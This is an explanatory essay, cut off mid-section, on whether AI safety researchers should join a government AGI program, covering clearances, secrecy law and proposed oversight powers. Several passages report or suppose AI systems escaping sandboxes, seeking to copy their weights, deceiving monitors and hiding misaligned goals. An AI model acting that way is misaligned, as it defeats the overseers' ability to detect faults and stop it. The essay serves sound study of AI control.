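# Whether AI safety researchers should join a government AGI program or stay outside it

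## What a government AGI program would be, and what joining it would involve

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at essentially all cognitive work. In a government AGI program, a state would direct a project to build such AI and classify at least part of it, whoever formally owned the laboratories. Most public discussion concerns the United States, where private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now do this work and sell the resulting AI systems to the public.

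The definition is based on direction and secrecy because these would change a researcher's working life. A state could own half of every AI company and leave the research as open as before, or use contracts and classification rules to decide what each laboratory trains and who may hear about it without owning any of them.

Safety researchers work to find, measure or reduce the ways an AI system could cause severe harm, including by escaping human control. One might test whether a model behaves differently when there are signs that nobody is watching. Another might check how much a model helps someone trying to make a pathogen. They work in companies, universities, nonprofit groups and government testing centers, and they publish enough to check each other's claims across these institutions. Researchers in a classified program could not publish enough for outsiders to check their claims. Each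 researcher would have to decide whether to join the program, refuse, or advise it from a job it does not control.

### How near such a program is

As of early December 2026, the United States has no publicly known government AGI program. It has a recommendation to start one, a Pentagon committee that studies AGI, a large science project that people sometimes mistake for an AGI effort, and a heated debate about who should own the AI companies.

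The first key recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published that November, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report. The report's definition of AGI is inconsistent. It begins with systems that are as good as or better than humans in every cognitive domain and ends with systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much higher bar.

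The commission named two steps. Congress would give the executive branch money and multiyear contracting authority to pay leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the top priority grade in defense supply, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. So even the "Manhattan Project" version would run through existing companies. Neither step concerns safety. The commission can only advise, and Congress has not set up the program.

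Congress did pass a smaller measure as part of the annual defense act. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) required the secretary of defense to form a committee by April 2026 to write policy for AI systems up to and including AGI. The Pentagon's second-ranking civilian and the country's second-ranking military officer lead it together. Its tasks include forecasting the path to AGI, monitoring what adversaries do, and working out how commanders could override such systems. It must send Congress a report, with a public unclassified part, by January 31, 2027, and its authority expires at the end of that year. The clause covers adopting and governing AGI but does not mandate building it.

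The Genesis Mission is less like a government AGI program than it sounds. President Trump's order of November 24, 2025, published as the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition but never mentions AGI. It directs the Energy Department to build a computing platform, train scientific models on federal data and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work, in fields such as biotechnology, fusion and critical materials. The goal stated in the department's press release is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (McKenzie, 2025). By July 2026, agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 projects, chosen from more than 5,000 applications, according to Stan's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026).

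The White House order shows what joining a government AI effort involves. It requires the platform to meet classification rules and calls for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" of users and outside collaborators. If an administration wanted an AGI program, the Energy Department would already have computers, laboratories and a procedure for admitting people.

Government ownership of AI companies was debated for much of 2026. In June, the R Street Institute's free-market critique, *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reviewed the proposals at the time. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own 50 percent of the large AI companies, and senior Trump officials were reportedly in early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing. The critique calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes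 "soft," and rejects both because officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches deserve support. In July, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating 5 percent stakes for US sovereign funds. In November, Ackerman's left-wing *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) called for seizing the companies without compensation.

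Almost none of this would create a government AGI program in the sense used here. Owning 5 percent of a company, or even 50 percent, does not make any of its experiments classified. The legal route Ackerman proposes matters more than his politics, because a president with quite different aims might also use the Defense Production Act. That law lets the president control the distribution of scarce supplies and compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defense. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes that if the government claimed enough of the advanced computing power for its own project, nobody else could train a leading model, and the result would resemble nationalization even though no company had changed hands. She adds that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

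The motive for such a move would probably be to prevent theft. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Officials who take this risk seriously will want guards, vetted staff and closed networks, which would make the program secret almost as a side effect.

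A government AGI program would not have to be secret. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) propose a national effort modeled on the Apollo moon program, which was public and civilian-led. An open program could still be large, since they estimate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 percent of national output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. They object to the Manhattan model because AGI will have uses everywhere, the knowledge has already spread too far to lock up, and a secret military program would feed public distrust and a race with China. Under their design, many safety researchers could join and keep publishing, which would resolve most of the dilemma.

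Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) recounts this in a critique of the nuclear comparison, and stresses that the heads of AI companies release powerful models to the general public, which has no equivalent in the nuclear world. The Manhattan Project built its laboratories from scratch, whereas a government AGI program would have to take over, or contract with, companies that already have products, customers and thousands of staff.

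### Four ways of being involved

A direct employee works for the government or for a national laboratory that carries out the program. This is the clearest case of joining: the person applies, goes through vetting and takes the job. Joining this way can be expensive, because federal conflict-of-interest law bars government employees from taking part in matters that affect their own financial holdings. A researcher with stock in an AI company would normally have to sell it or stay out of much of the work.

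Someone at a private laboratory might end up in the program without ever deciding to join. The employer accepts a classified contract, willingly or under the Defense Production Act, and the government begins to require secure buildings and cleared staff. The researcher's job stays the same for a while, but then the interesting work becomes restricted to people with clearances. The researcher must then decide whether to leave, and colleagues, unfinished research and perhaps unvested shares are all reasons to stay. Because the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed to pay existing companies, this would probably be the most common way into a program of the kind it recommended. Both the direct employee and the absorbed laboratory employee are insiders, because they hold a clearance and have no independent post.

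A cleared adviser sees classified work part-time and keeps a job elsewhere, usually at a university. Federal law lets a department use such people as "special government employees" for up to 130 days a year. The adviser signs the same secrecy agreements as the insider and can lose access just as quickly, but would still have a salary from the other job.

The outside critic has no clearance and works from public or independently gathered evidence, such as published papers, leaked documents printed in newspapers, and tests on publicly available models. No review office reads the critic's drafts, but the critic cannot see the program's best model or the results that alarmed the people who built it.

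None of these positions carries technical authority, meaning a formal power to block, delay or set conditions on a technical step. A program could create that power. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, for a project that does not exist, that Congress authorize a board of technical experts to approve or refuse the training of new models, and that technical staff be able to trigger emergency pauses. Without something like this, an insider, like an adviser, has at most a right to be heard.

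### What a clearance does

A security clearance is a revocable government decision that a person may receive classified information. It involves a background check, and the obligations that come with access last for life.

To get a security clearance, a person needs an agency, or a company with a classified contract, to sponsor them for a job that requires access. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire on past addresses, employers, finances, drug use, criminal record, foreign travel and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers against records and, for the highest clearances, interview the applicant and people who know them. Some agencies also require a polygraph. The process often takes months. For AI researchers, foreign contacts would be the slow part to check, since so many have co-authors, former students or spouses from other countries.

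An official then weighs the file against federal guidelines. Doubt counts against the applicant, so the official denies the application if the evidence is evenly balanced.

A newly cleared person signs a nondisclosure agreement before seeing any classified information. The standard form prohibits the signer from ever revealing classified information without authorization, whether it was learned in conversation or from marked documents. It also gives the government any money the signer earns from a breach. The agreement still applies after the job ends, so someone who works in the program for two years at age 30 is still bound by it at 70.

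Under the need-to-know rule, a person with a clearance sees only the classified information their assigned task requires, and whoever holds the information decides whether the task requires it. Particularly sensitive work is divided into compartments, each with its own list of people whom security officers have "read in," often after those people have signed a further agreement. Two people with the same top-secret clearance who work in adjoining offices may therefore be barred from telling each other what they do.

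Compartmentalization could make it hard for safety researchers to judge whether a model is dangerous. That depends on how capable the model is, how well its safeguards hold and what its owners plan to do with it. A program could put those three facts in separate compartments, so a researcher inside might know only one part of the program well. For example, the researcher might know that a model had deceived its monitors in a test without knowing that another office planned to connect the same model to a weapons network.

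The next obligation, prepublication review, continues after people leave the job. Those who have held certain clearances must submit writing to the government before they publish it or even show a draft to an editor. The scope depends on the agency and the agreement. The agreement for compartmented intelligence covers any text, including fiction, that describes such information or related activities. Reviewers are supposed to remove only classified material from former employees' writing, but former employees still have to wait for an answer.

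This duty got its legal force from *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a CIA officer who had served in Saigon, published a book about the agency's conduct during the fall of South Vietnam without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained any secrets, but the Supreme Court still made him give up all his profits from it because he had broken his promise to let the agency review it first. A safety researcher under the same duty could breach it by publishing an accurate warning without review, even if the warning contained nothing classified.

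Later challenges have also failed. In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), five former intelligence and military employees argued that the review rules were vague, that reviews took too long, and that officials approved favored authors' work more easily. A federal appeals court found that they had standing to sue but rejected their claims, relying on *Snepp*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022. Under current law, a former insider who wants to write about the program must submit the manuscript for review by the government that runs it, and has little prospect of overturning the review system in court.

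Finally, a clearance can be revoked. An agency can suspend access immediately and decide later whether to revoke the clearance. The person normally gets written reasons and an appeal within the executive branch. Courts offer little help because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). In that case, the Navy denied a clearance to a laborer at a submarine base over his criminal record and past drinking, then dismissed him because his job required one. The Supreme Court said that nobody has a right to a clearance, and held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of the denial. Lower courts have mostly read the decision as barring them from reviewing the merits of revocations too, though they will hear some constitutional claims.

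Revoking a researcher's security clearance therefore amounts to a dismissal that is very hard to contest. Even the most eminent person in a field can lose a clearance, as J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, did in 1954. An adviser with a university chair would get by financially after a revocation, but an employee might not.

### Information that is secret from birth

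All of these duties bind people who agreed to them. One American category of secrecy can also apply to people who never agreed to it, so whether a similar category ever covers AI matters a great deal to anyone planning to stay outside the program.

Information ordinarily becomes secret when an official decides to classify it. Executive Order 13526, which sets the general rules, lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. Officials can therefore classify a private laboratory's new training method if the laboratory develops it under a government contract, but not if the laboratory develops it for itself.

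The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, works differently. It defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on using those materials to generate energy. Such information is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has reviewed it, and stays secret until the government releases it. The government interprets the Act as applying no matter who produces the information, so a physicist with no clearance or government contract could produce Restricted Data at home.

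Courts have barely tested that reading. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The article's author, Howard Morland, had never held a clearance and had pieced the account together from open sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, and no higher court ruled on whether the Constitution allows information to be born secret.

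No comparable category covers AI. The White House order on the Genesis Mission relies on existing classification rules and creates no new kind of secret. The nearest substitutes are the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 and export controls, and both are limited. The Act lets the government suppress a patent application even from an inventor with no government ties, but it affects only people who file for patents. Export controls restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners but generally exempt published research. However, a tester who got a model to produce a correct warhead design would probably be holding Restricted Data, because the rules for nuclear information apply even when a model generates it.

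If Congress passed a law for AI like the Atomic Energy Act, outside critics could do much less. Their independent experiments on how capable a model is, or on how its safeguards fail, could become secret as they ran them. The case for staying outside assumes that Congress won't pass such a law, and so far it hasn't.

### Who cannot join

Many safety researchers could not join a program that required a security clearance, because they are not US citizens. Executive Order 12968 (1995) reserves clearances for citizens, so even permanent residents do not qualify. An agency may give a noncitizen with special expertise limited access to a particular project, but only up to the level of secrecy that the United States would share with that person's country, and only if investigators can check the previous ten years of the person's life. A Chinese citizen would therefore get practically no access.

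In June 2026 a nationality rule from outside the clearance system affected the staff of a US laboratory. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, ordering the company to suspend exports of both models and to keep foreign nationals from using them, wherever they lived. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that the administration acted because it feared Chinese or Russian intelligence services could get hold of the models and use them for cyberattacks. Officials believed they had found a way around a safeguard meant to stop Fable from hunting for software weaknesses to attack.

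The order applied to foreigners inside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that this included Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, who could no longer lawfully use the company's newest models. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. It disputed the grounds for the order because the bypass it had seen turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts," but that the order had not come from such a process.

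The order lasted 18 days. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns. Users began to regain access on July 1, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the episode an escalation in the use of export controls against foreign nationals' access to leading models, and advised AI companies to consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality.

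The episode lasted only eighteen days, and the government was not taking over the laboratory, but it bears on more than one of the four kinds of involvement. A letter was enough to cut a laboratory's foreign staff off from its own models, and absorption into a classified program would do roughly the same to them permanently. Because Anthropic shut the models down completely, outside researchers, including citizens, lost access too, so critics who rely on testing public models could not continue that work on them.

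The citizenship rule rests on an executive order, which a president can amend. The Manhattan Project included non-citizens. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he led the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, and a team of British scientists worked at Los Alamos. A government desperate for AI talent could make similar exceptions, but the June order suggests that the government is currently inclined against them.

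### Three positions and what divides them

Researchers who could get a clearance have three main options. The argument for joining is that people inside the program will decide what to train, what to test and when to stop, so some of them should be people who understand the dangers. The argument for staying outside is that the program would gain a safety researcher's skill and reputation while secrecy rules prevented the researcher from warning anyone, so the researcher does more good by refusing and speaking freely. The argument for advising is that someone with a clearance and an independent post can see the real evidence and still be free to give an unwelcome opinion.

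People who hold these views often agree about how dangerous AGI is. They disagree about how institutions and the people in them behave, and evidence can inform much of that disagreement. One question is whether scientists inside secret weapons programs have changed what those programs did, or only how well they did it. Others are whether belonging to such a program slowly alters what a scientist counts as an acceptable risk, whether anyone with power hears about it when an insider objects or resigns, and how much a critic without access can find out and get changed. Another is replaceability, or how far someone else would do the same work if a given person refused. Joining or refusing makes little difference if the replacement would be just as careful, and more if the replacement would be worse.

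Even if all of these questions were answered perfectly, people would still disagree about whether a researcher who helps build something dangerous shares responsibility for it. Some hold that the researcher does, even if it would have been built anyway, and historical evidence cannot settle whether they are right.

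## The case for joining

The argument for joining holds only if the state will take charge of AGI whether or not safety researchers take part, and if someone inside the program can change what the state does with it.

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired that year, made the best-known argument for the first premise. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

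Aschenbrenner's main reason for wanting a government project is the risk of theft. An expert he cites thought that cutting the odds of China being able to steal an AGI's weights to below ten percent would more or less require one. Aschenbrenner also thinks that no chief executive should command what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that competing companies will not slow down for safety, while a merged project could.

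Aschenbrenner argues that if a government AGI project is coming anyway, it should come early, and that the biggest open question is whether it will be competent. He is not confident that it will be, and he complains that hardly anyone has worked out how to organize it or check its power. He still writes that for those asked to join, "it will be our duty to serve the free world."

Aschenbrenner is also an AI investor, as Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), and trillions in public spending on chips would presumably help many AI investments. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compared his forecast with events up to May 2026 and found most of the technical predictions it examined correct or on course. The political predictions mostly were not. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not spent the trillions, and the government had not used the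 Defense Production Act for such a project. Some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later, so he could still be right.

Others reject the reasoning as well as the dates. The reply *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* argues that the government can protect the secrets of the B-2 bomber, which needs electricity and jet engines, without locking up everyone who understands electricity. The government could likewise close off only the last few steps of AI development, and most safety research might then stay in the open.

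In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought also argued that a single project is not inevitable, because the government could work with several companies through defense contracts. But if those contracts were classified, the companies' staff would still have to decide whether to join. Forethought agreed that if centralization is coming, people should push early for a good version of it. It also judged that good and bad versions of a single project differ more than one project differs from several. This judgment supports the case for joining more than Aschenbrenner's dates do, because it implies that the people who shape a program could matter a great deal.

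### Four channels of influence

An insider could influence a program by seeing its models and accidents, doing the safety research, holding technical authority, or being the expert officials consult when they need advice quickly. A person might have one of these forms of influence without the others, and they fail for different reasons.

Access to the real models matters because laboratories do not publish everything that worries them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report for the consultancy Gladstone AI based on more than 100 interviews, describes an unpublished experiment in which researchers at a leading laboratory tested whether their best model could break out of a closed software environment. The model got much further than any of them had expected. An insider with access to the logs would learn of such a result and could rerun the test, but the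 need-to-know rule could keep the result from most insiders. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the details of a given breakthrough, and he wants them vetted, separated and monitored.

Researchers who join could work on making the program's own models safer. They could design monitoring, look for signs of deception and test whether safeguards still work on stronger models, all of which takes access to the weights and a lot of computing power. Harris and Harris argue that the market won't pay for this research because companies mostly use today's control techniques to protect their brands and have little commercial reason to develop methods that would work on AI far more capable than people. They want the government to fund the research and reserve a significant share of the project's computers and staff for it. If the government did this, a researcher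 might get more done inside the program than at a company. Even if the program's leaders cared little about safety, a handful of worried staff could add safeguards that need few resources, as long as nobody stopped them.

Technical authority is the most valuable channel of influence, because a researcher who could stop a training run would not have to persuade the people in charge. It is also the channel a program is least likely to offer by default.

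The fourth channel is advising officials in a crisis, which requires no formal power. Aschenbrenner imagines a week in which the safety measurements on a new model look ambiguous and researchers no longer quite understand what is going on. They are considering a three-month delay when intelligence arrives that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Officials would turn to someone they already knew, who was already cleared and could answer the same day. Vetting is slow, and can take years according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, so an expert who waited for the crisis before applying would probably miss it. This is one of the better arguments for joining early, although officials can ignore the advice or ask somebody more agreeable.

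### Why one researcher left industry for government

Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before taking his first government job in April 2024, at Britain's AI Safety Institute. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), studies the risks of advanced AI and tests models.

Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself. Every technical approach still had important milestones to reach before anyone could rely on it, and many of the problems were years old. Researchers needed time, and he thought governments could help companies coordinate on taking it despite market pressure to hurry. He also expected to have more impact at the institute. Safety teams everywhere were short of people, but the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, especially among senior researchers. All but one of the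 many people he asked for advice thought the institute was the better choice.

Safety researchers made a similar argument in online forums that year, as colleagues were leaving OpenAI. They argued that one more informed person would make a bigger difference in government, because governments were still unsure what to do, while people in the laboratories had already thought hard about AGI and were under heavy competitive pressure. The objection was that the laboratories would end up with nobody who worried about safety. Those in favor of leaving replied that better pay and less bureaucracy would keep plenty of such people in the laboratories.

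Irving had a personal reason for joining UK AISI too. Safety work in a laboratory also speeds up AI, and although he thought the tradeoff was often worth it, living with it day to day made him uneasy. Moving to the institute relieved that unease, because UK AISI does not build AGI. A government AGI program would, so a researcher who joined one would feel the unease again, probably more strongly. This part of his account therefore counts against joining.

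Irving's experience supports the argument for arriving early. While deciding whether to join, he asked what he would work on if others already had the testing covered. Someone asked what he thought, and he filled a whiteboard with topics. He then spent most of his time on a subject of his own, the arguments and evidence that would show a model cannot escape control. However, he was writing on his employer's website, in a post that ends by inviting people to apply, and a senior scientist can expect more freedom than most recruits.

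In an American program built around existing companies, the government's own staff might do mostly oversight. Most of the specialists Harris and Harris asked, including some government officials, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day. Harris and Harris recommend that it supervise the project instead, closely monitoring security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Safety researchers are well suited to monitoring control of the AI.

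### What inside authority would consist of

Hastings-Woodhouse has described these powers in the most detail. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and designed safeguards for a centralized US project, without arguing for or against one.

Technical teams would have to report on their models regularly, perhaps quarterly, and whenever they increased "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by a set amount. They would also have to report as soon as a model showed any capability on a predefined list. The threshold for reporting would be well below the threshold for stopping, so that leaders heard about a problem while they still had time to act.

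Staff who disagreed with a decision could use a dissent channel. Many government dissent channels only pass complaints upward. Hastings-Woodhouse wants one that has to resolve them, like the process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. There, each case is reviewed by three people, ideally experts from outside the complainant's chain of command. In her version, the complainant could appeal, and could stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue the case.

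Under one proposal, any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line. A saboteur could abuse this by pretending to be worried about safety, so a pause of more than about an hour would require senior approval.

Civilians would run the board of technical experts. A team would need its approval to train a large new model, to use the model inside the project, and to give it access to more systems or data. Each time, the team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough for the next step. The most consequential decisions would require a supermajority. The board could rule only on technical safety and would leave strategy to others, though she concedes that fear of falling behind could still affect how much risk its members accepted.

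She expects these rules to cause delays. Nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than those of 2025, when she wrote, so a board that applied the standard strictly would sometimes have to say no.

Harris and Harris ask for less. A former senior intelligence executive suggested a kind of ombudsman for AI control to them, and they recommend at least one full-time technical expert who reports directly to the project's leaders and has "some amount of authority" over development and deployment across the whole project. The leaders responsible for strategy, security and control would each have to approve the riskiest training runs. Harris and Harris want these approvals to be fast because their main aim is for the United States to stay ahead of China.

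### A dangerous capability appears in training

Suppose a government AGI program is training a new model, and a junior tester checks a saved copy late one night. The model breaks out of its closed software environment and starts looking for a way to copy its weights to another machine.

Harris and Harris recount a milder case from a 2024 hacking exercise. A bug kept the exercise from starting, and OpenAI's o1-preview model scanned the network for the cause without being told to. It found an interface that the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to get out of its container and retrieve the answer.

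Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, breaking out would presumably be on the list of capabilities that staff must report, so neither the tester nor the tester's manager could decide to keep it quiet. An emergency message would go simultaneously to the president, the board, the internal auditors and a separate team that estimates risk. She models this on CRITIC, the system American agencies use for urgent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

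The tester calls the person on pause duty, a senior colleague whose only task is to stop the run when asked. That colleague has no contact with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. Within an hour of the run stopping, the tester sends a written justification to the compliance and risk teams. If they find the threat credible, the board and a senior official hear the case a few hours later, and the board then decides whether the run can resume.

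As a quick fix, the tester's manager suggests training the model until it stops breaking out in tests. The tester thinks this would only teach the model to hide the behavior, and takes the disagreement to the dissent panel. The run also stays stopped unless the team persuades a supermajority of the board that the fixed model is safe.

Suppose the same tester finds the same behavior in a program without any of these powers. The tester tells the manager, and secrecy rules may forbid telling anyone else. The manager tells the head of training, who has a deadline. One of them could stop the run, but no rule requires it, and the president finds out only if the program's director chooses to report it. The quick fix now looks attractive, and by the next afternoon the model passes the test and training continues.

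Many of the laboratory insiders whom Harris and Harris interviewed doubted that their leaders would act on signs of deception while under extreme pressure to release new capabilities. Readers cannot check anonymous interviews, and people who agree to talk to outside investigators may be unhappier than their colleagues. But the incentive the insiders describe is easy to believe.

The tester could still go to an inspector general. But Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the law that protects contractors covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger." That is hard to prove when experts disagree about how likely the danger is and when it would come. She suggests that a reasonable belief should be enough.

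The tester had the same access and did the same research in both programs. In the second program, the tester could also have been the expert the head of training consulted. But the run would still have continued if the head of training had disagreed with the tester.

### Whether early entrants could write the powers

Critics of joining can argue that researchers who have a seat but no technical authority can only give advice. Precedent supports them. In 1945 four physicists advised the Interim Committee, which helped plan American nuclear policy, but they were not full members and their recommendations were not binding. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites today, has more power but still cannot give orders. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Energy Department must give the board access and respond to its recommendations but need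 not accept them. The closest precedent she finds for a board with binding votes is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is best known for its work with civilian reactors. She is therefore asking a secret AGI program to accept more outside control than the nuclear weapons program does.

Supporters reply that someone has to write the program's rules, and the first people to join will have the best chance to do so. Harris and Harris argue that a project must have checks in place well before it needs them, because a small group that already controlled very powerful AI could corrupt any checks added later. If they are right, researchers who wait to join until the program is well designed may leave others to design it badly.

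This reply is persuasive for powers that the program's managers could create on their own authority, such as a pause contact, a list of reportable capabilities and a dissent panel. An early recruit could draft all of these in the first months, when the managers might be glad of the help. The reply is weak for a board with binding votes, which would need an act of Congress. People outside the program can lobby for that at least as well as people inside, and more openly. Managers can also abolish the rules they create, and Forethought asks what would stop a centralized project from ignoring its checks once it had become hugely powerful.

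Researchers probably have the most bargaining power before they sign. A program that badly wanted a particular team could agree in writing to give it the power to pause training, and it would find the same demand harder to refuse if several researchers made it together. Their bargaining power depends on how easily the program could hire someone else. They could ask for the name of the person who can stop a training run, and for a rule on who must be told about a dangerous result even if the manager objects.

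## The case for staying outside

Some researchers would refuse to join even if the program named the person who could stop a training run, for any of three independent reasons. They may think that secrecy itself makes the program unsafe, that their skill and reputation would help it do things they oppose, or that safety research speeds up the technology it is supposed to restrain.

### Too few people to catch mistakes

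Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who left OpenAI in 2024, argued against secrecy in the AI Futures Project's 2025 paper *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He was thinking of a company working closely with the White House, but a classified government program fits his assumptions even better.

He guessed that a new capability typically existed inside a laboratory for three to nine months before the public heard of it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen this delay because they would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and an order to stop. Secrecy would also be easier than in past projects, since AI would do much of the research and fewer people would need to know. He expected the leaders to tell the president early. If an employee blew the whistle to a president who knew nothing, the White House might shut the project down, but a president who had already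 approved it would see the employee as a traitor.

By that stage, a few dozen people would be responsible for making the AI trustworthy and for finding out whether they had succeeded. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which worries to act on. The project might have to decide whether to accept a redesign that would let researchers monitor the model's thoughts but would take a lot of time and money, leave the model weaker, and might not work. It might also have to decide whether a model that behaves well in every test is pretending. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Kokotajlo expects arguments with equally high stakes inside an AGI project, but with more speculation and fewer calculations.

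Some faults in an AI's goals would lead it to stop its developers from noticing them. A small group might still cope with faults that remained in place until somebody found them, but a single hidden fault could be catastrophic once the AI was more capable than its developers and had wide permissions. Kokotajlo thinks hurried, largely automated development would produce at least a few hidden faults. He thinks the most likely result is a superhuman AI with goals its developers did not intend, run by a small group who believe it is safe. If they were right about its safety, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else, which he thinks would tempt even good people.

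He used to believe that openness was the greater danger, because it would set off a race that the least careful competitor would win. He now thinks the race is happening anyway and that the Chinese government would find out about an American project even if the American public did not. He notes that the leaders of the Manhattan Project kept it secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo proposes keeping the weights secure while opening up most of what outsiders would need to judge the danger. A company would publish its safety case and the test scores of its best internal models, and let employees criticize the safety case in public without asking permission. It would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally. He thinks this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the checking. He admits that the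 same few people would still make the decisions, but they would hear from many more people who could point out their mistakes.

On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* thought these disclosures would greatly speed up rivals by pointing them to the right research directions, helping them attract investment and letting them train their own models on the leader's outputs. American companies probably do not spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos, so much of the disclosed information would be new to them. Another reader replied that a rule would apply to all the companies at once, and that it was unclear whether a company with a bigger lead would spend more on safety.

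The other problem was misuse, since laboratories do not give academics versions of their models that never refuse a request. Defenders of the proposal answered that a company could closely watch 10,000 known researchers. The objector largely accepted this answer and suggested limiting each researcher to a small amount of use and having human auditors review about one conversation in a thousand.

The reply about rivals works for American companies because Congress could bind them all, but the US government cannot bind China in the same way. For that reason, Kokotajlo's group later built its plans for openness around a treaty. In 2026 it compared four arrangements for a world in which the United States and China had agreed to slow AI development and inspect each other's work. All four would keep model weights secret.

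| Arrangement | What outsiders could see | New algorithms likely to leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code and experiments; anyone could pay to run their own | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports by US and Chinese auditors, with some parts removed | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing; researchers and auditors would stay on site and send no information out | About 14% |
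| Ban on large-scale AI research | No new models to inspect | Not applicable |

The group calls its leak estimates very rough. It recommends total research transparency because it worries more about badly informed regulation than about secret rival projects. It warns that under algorithmic security, too little information would get out for outsiders to supervise the people inside. A classified American program would be much the same, except that it would have no Chinese auditors. The group expects the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to dislike its favored plan. It also concedes that if companies had to publish all their safety research, they might avoid work that could embarrass them.

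Kokotajlo gives a strong reason to oppose a secret program, but his reasoning could also lead a researcher to join one. If only 30 people are checking the model, one more adds about 3 percent to the effort and may spot what the others missed. An outsider with no access to the model adds almost nothing to the checking but can campaign publicly for access, which an insider could hardly do.

Joe Benton chose to work from outside an AI company in August 2026, when he left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) doubts that politicians will find the will to restrain AI while outsiders cannot see the most advanced work, and he says he wants to show that independent checks are possible. Companies can choose to let METR in, but a classified program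 could admit only people with clearances. Work like METR's would therefore be most useful before the government had decided how closed the program would be.

### Withholding labor and approval

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, spent part of the Second World War working on how to predict the paths of aircraft so that gunners could hit them. After the war, a Boeing scientist working on guided missiles asked him for a copy of a wartime report. Wiener refused, and *The Atlantic Monthly* published his letter in January 1947 as "A Scientist Rebels".

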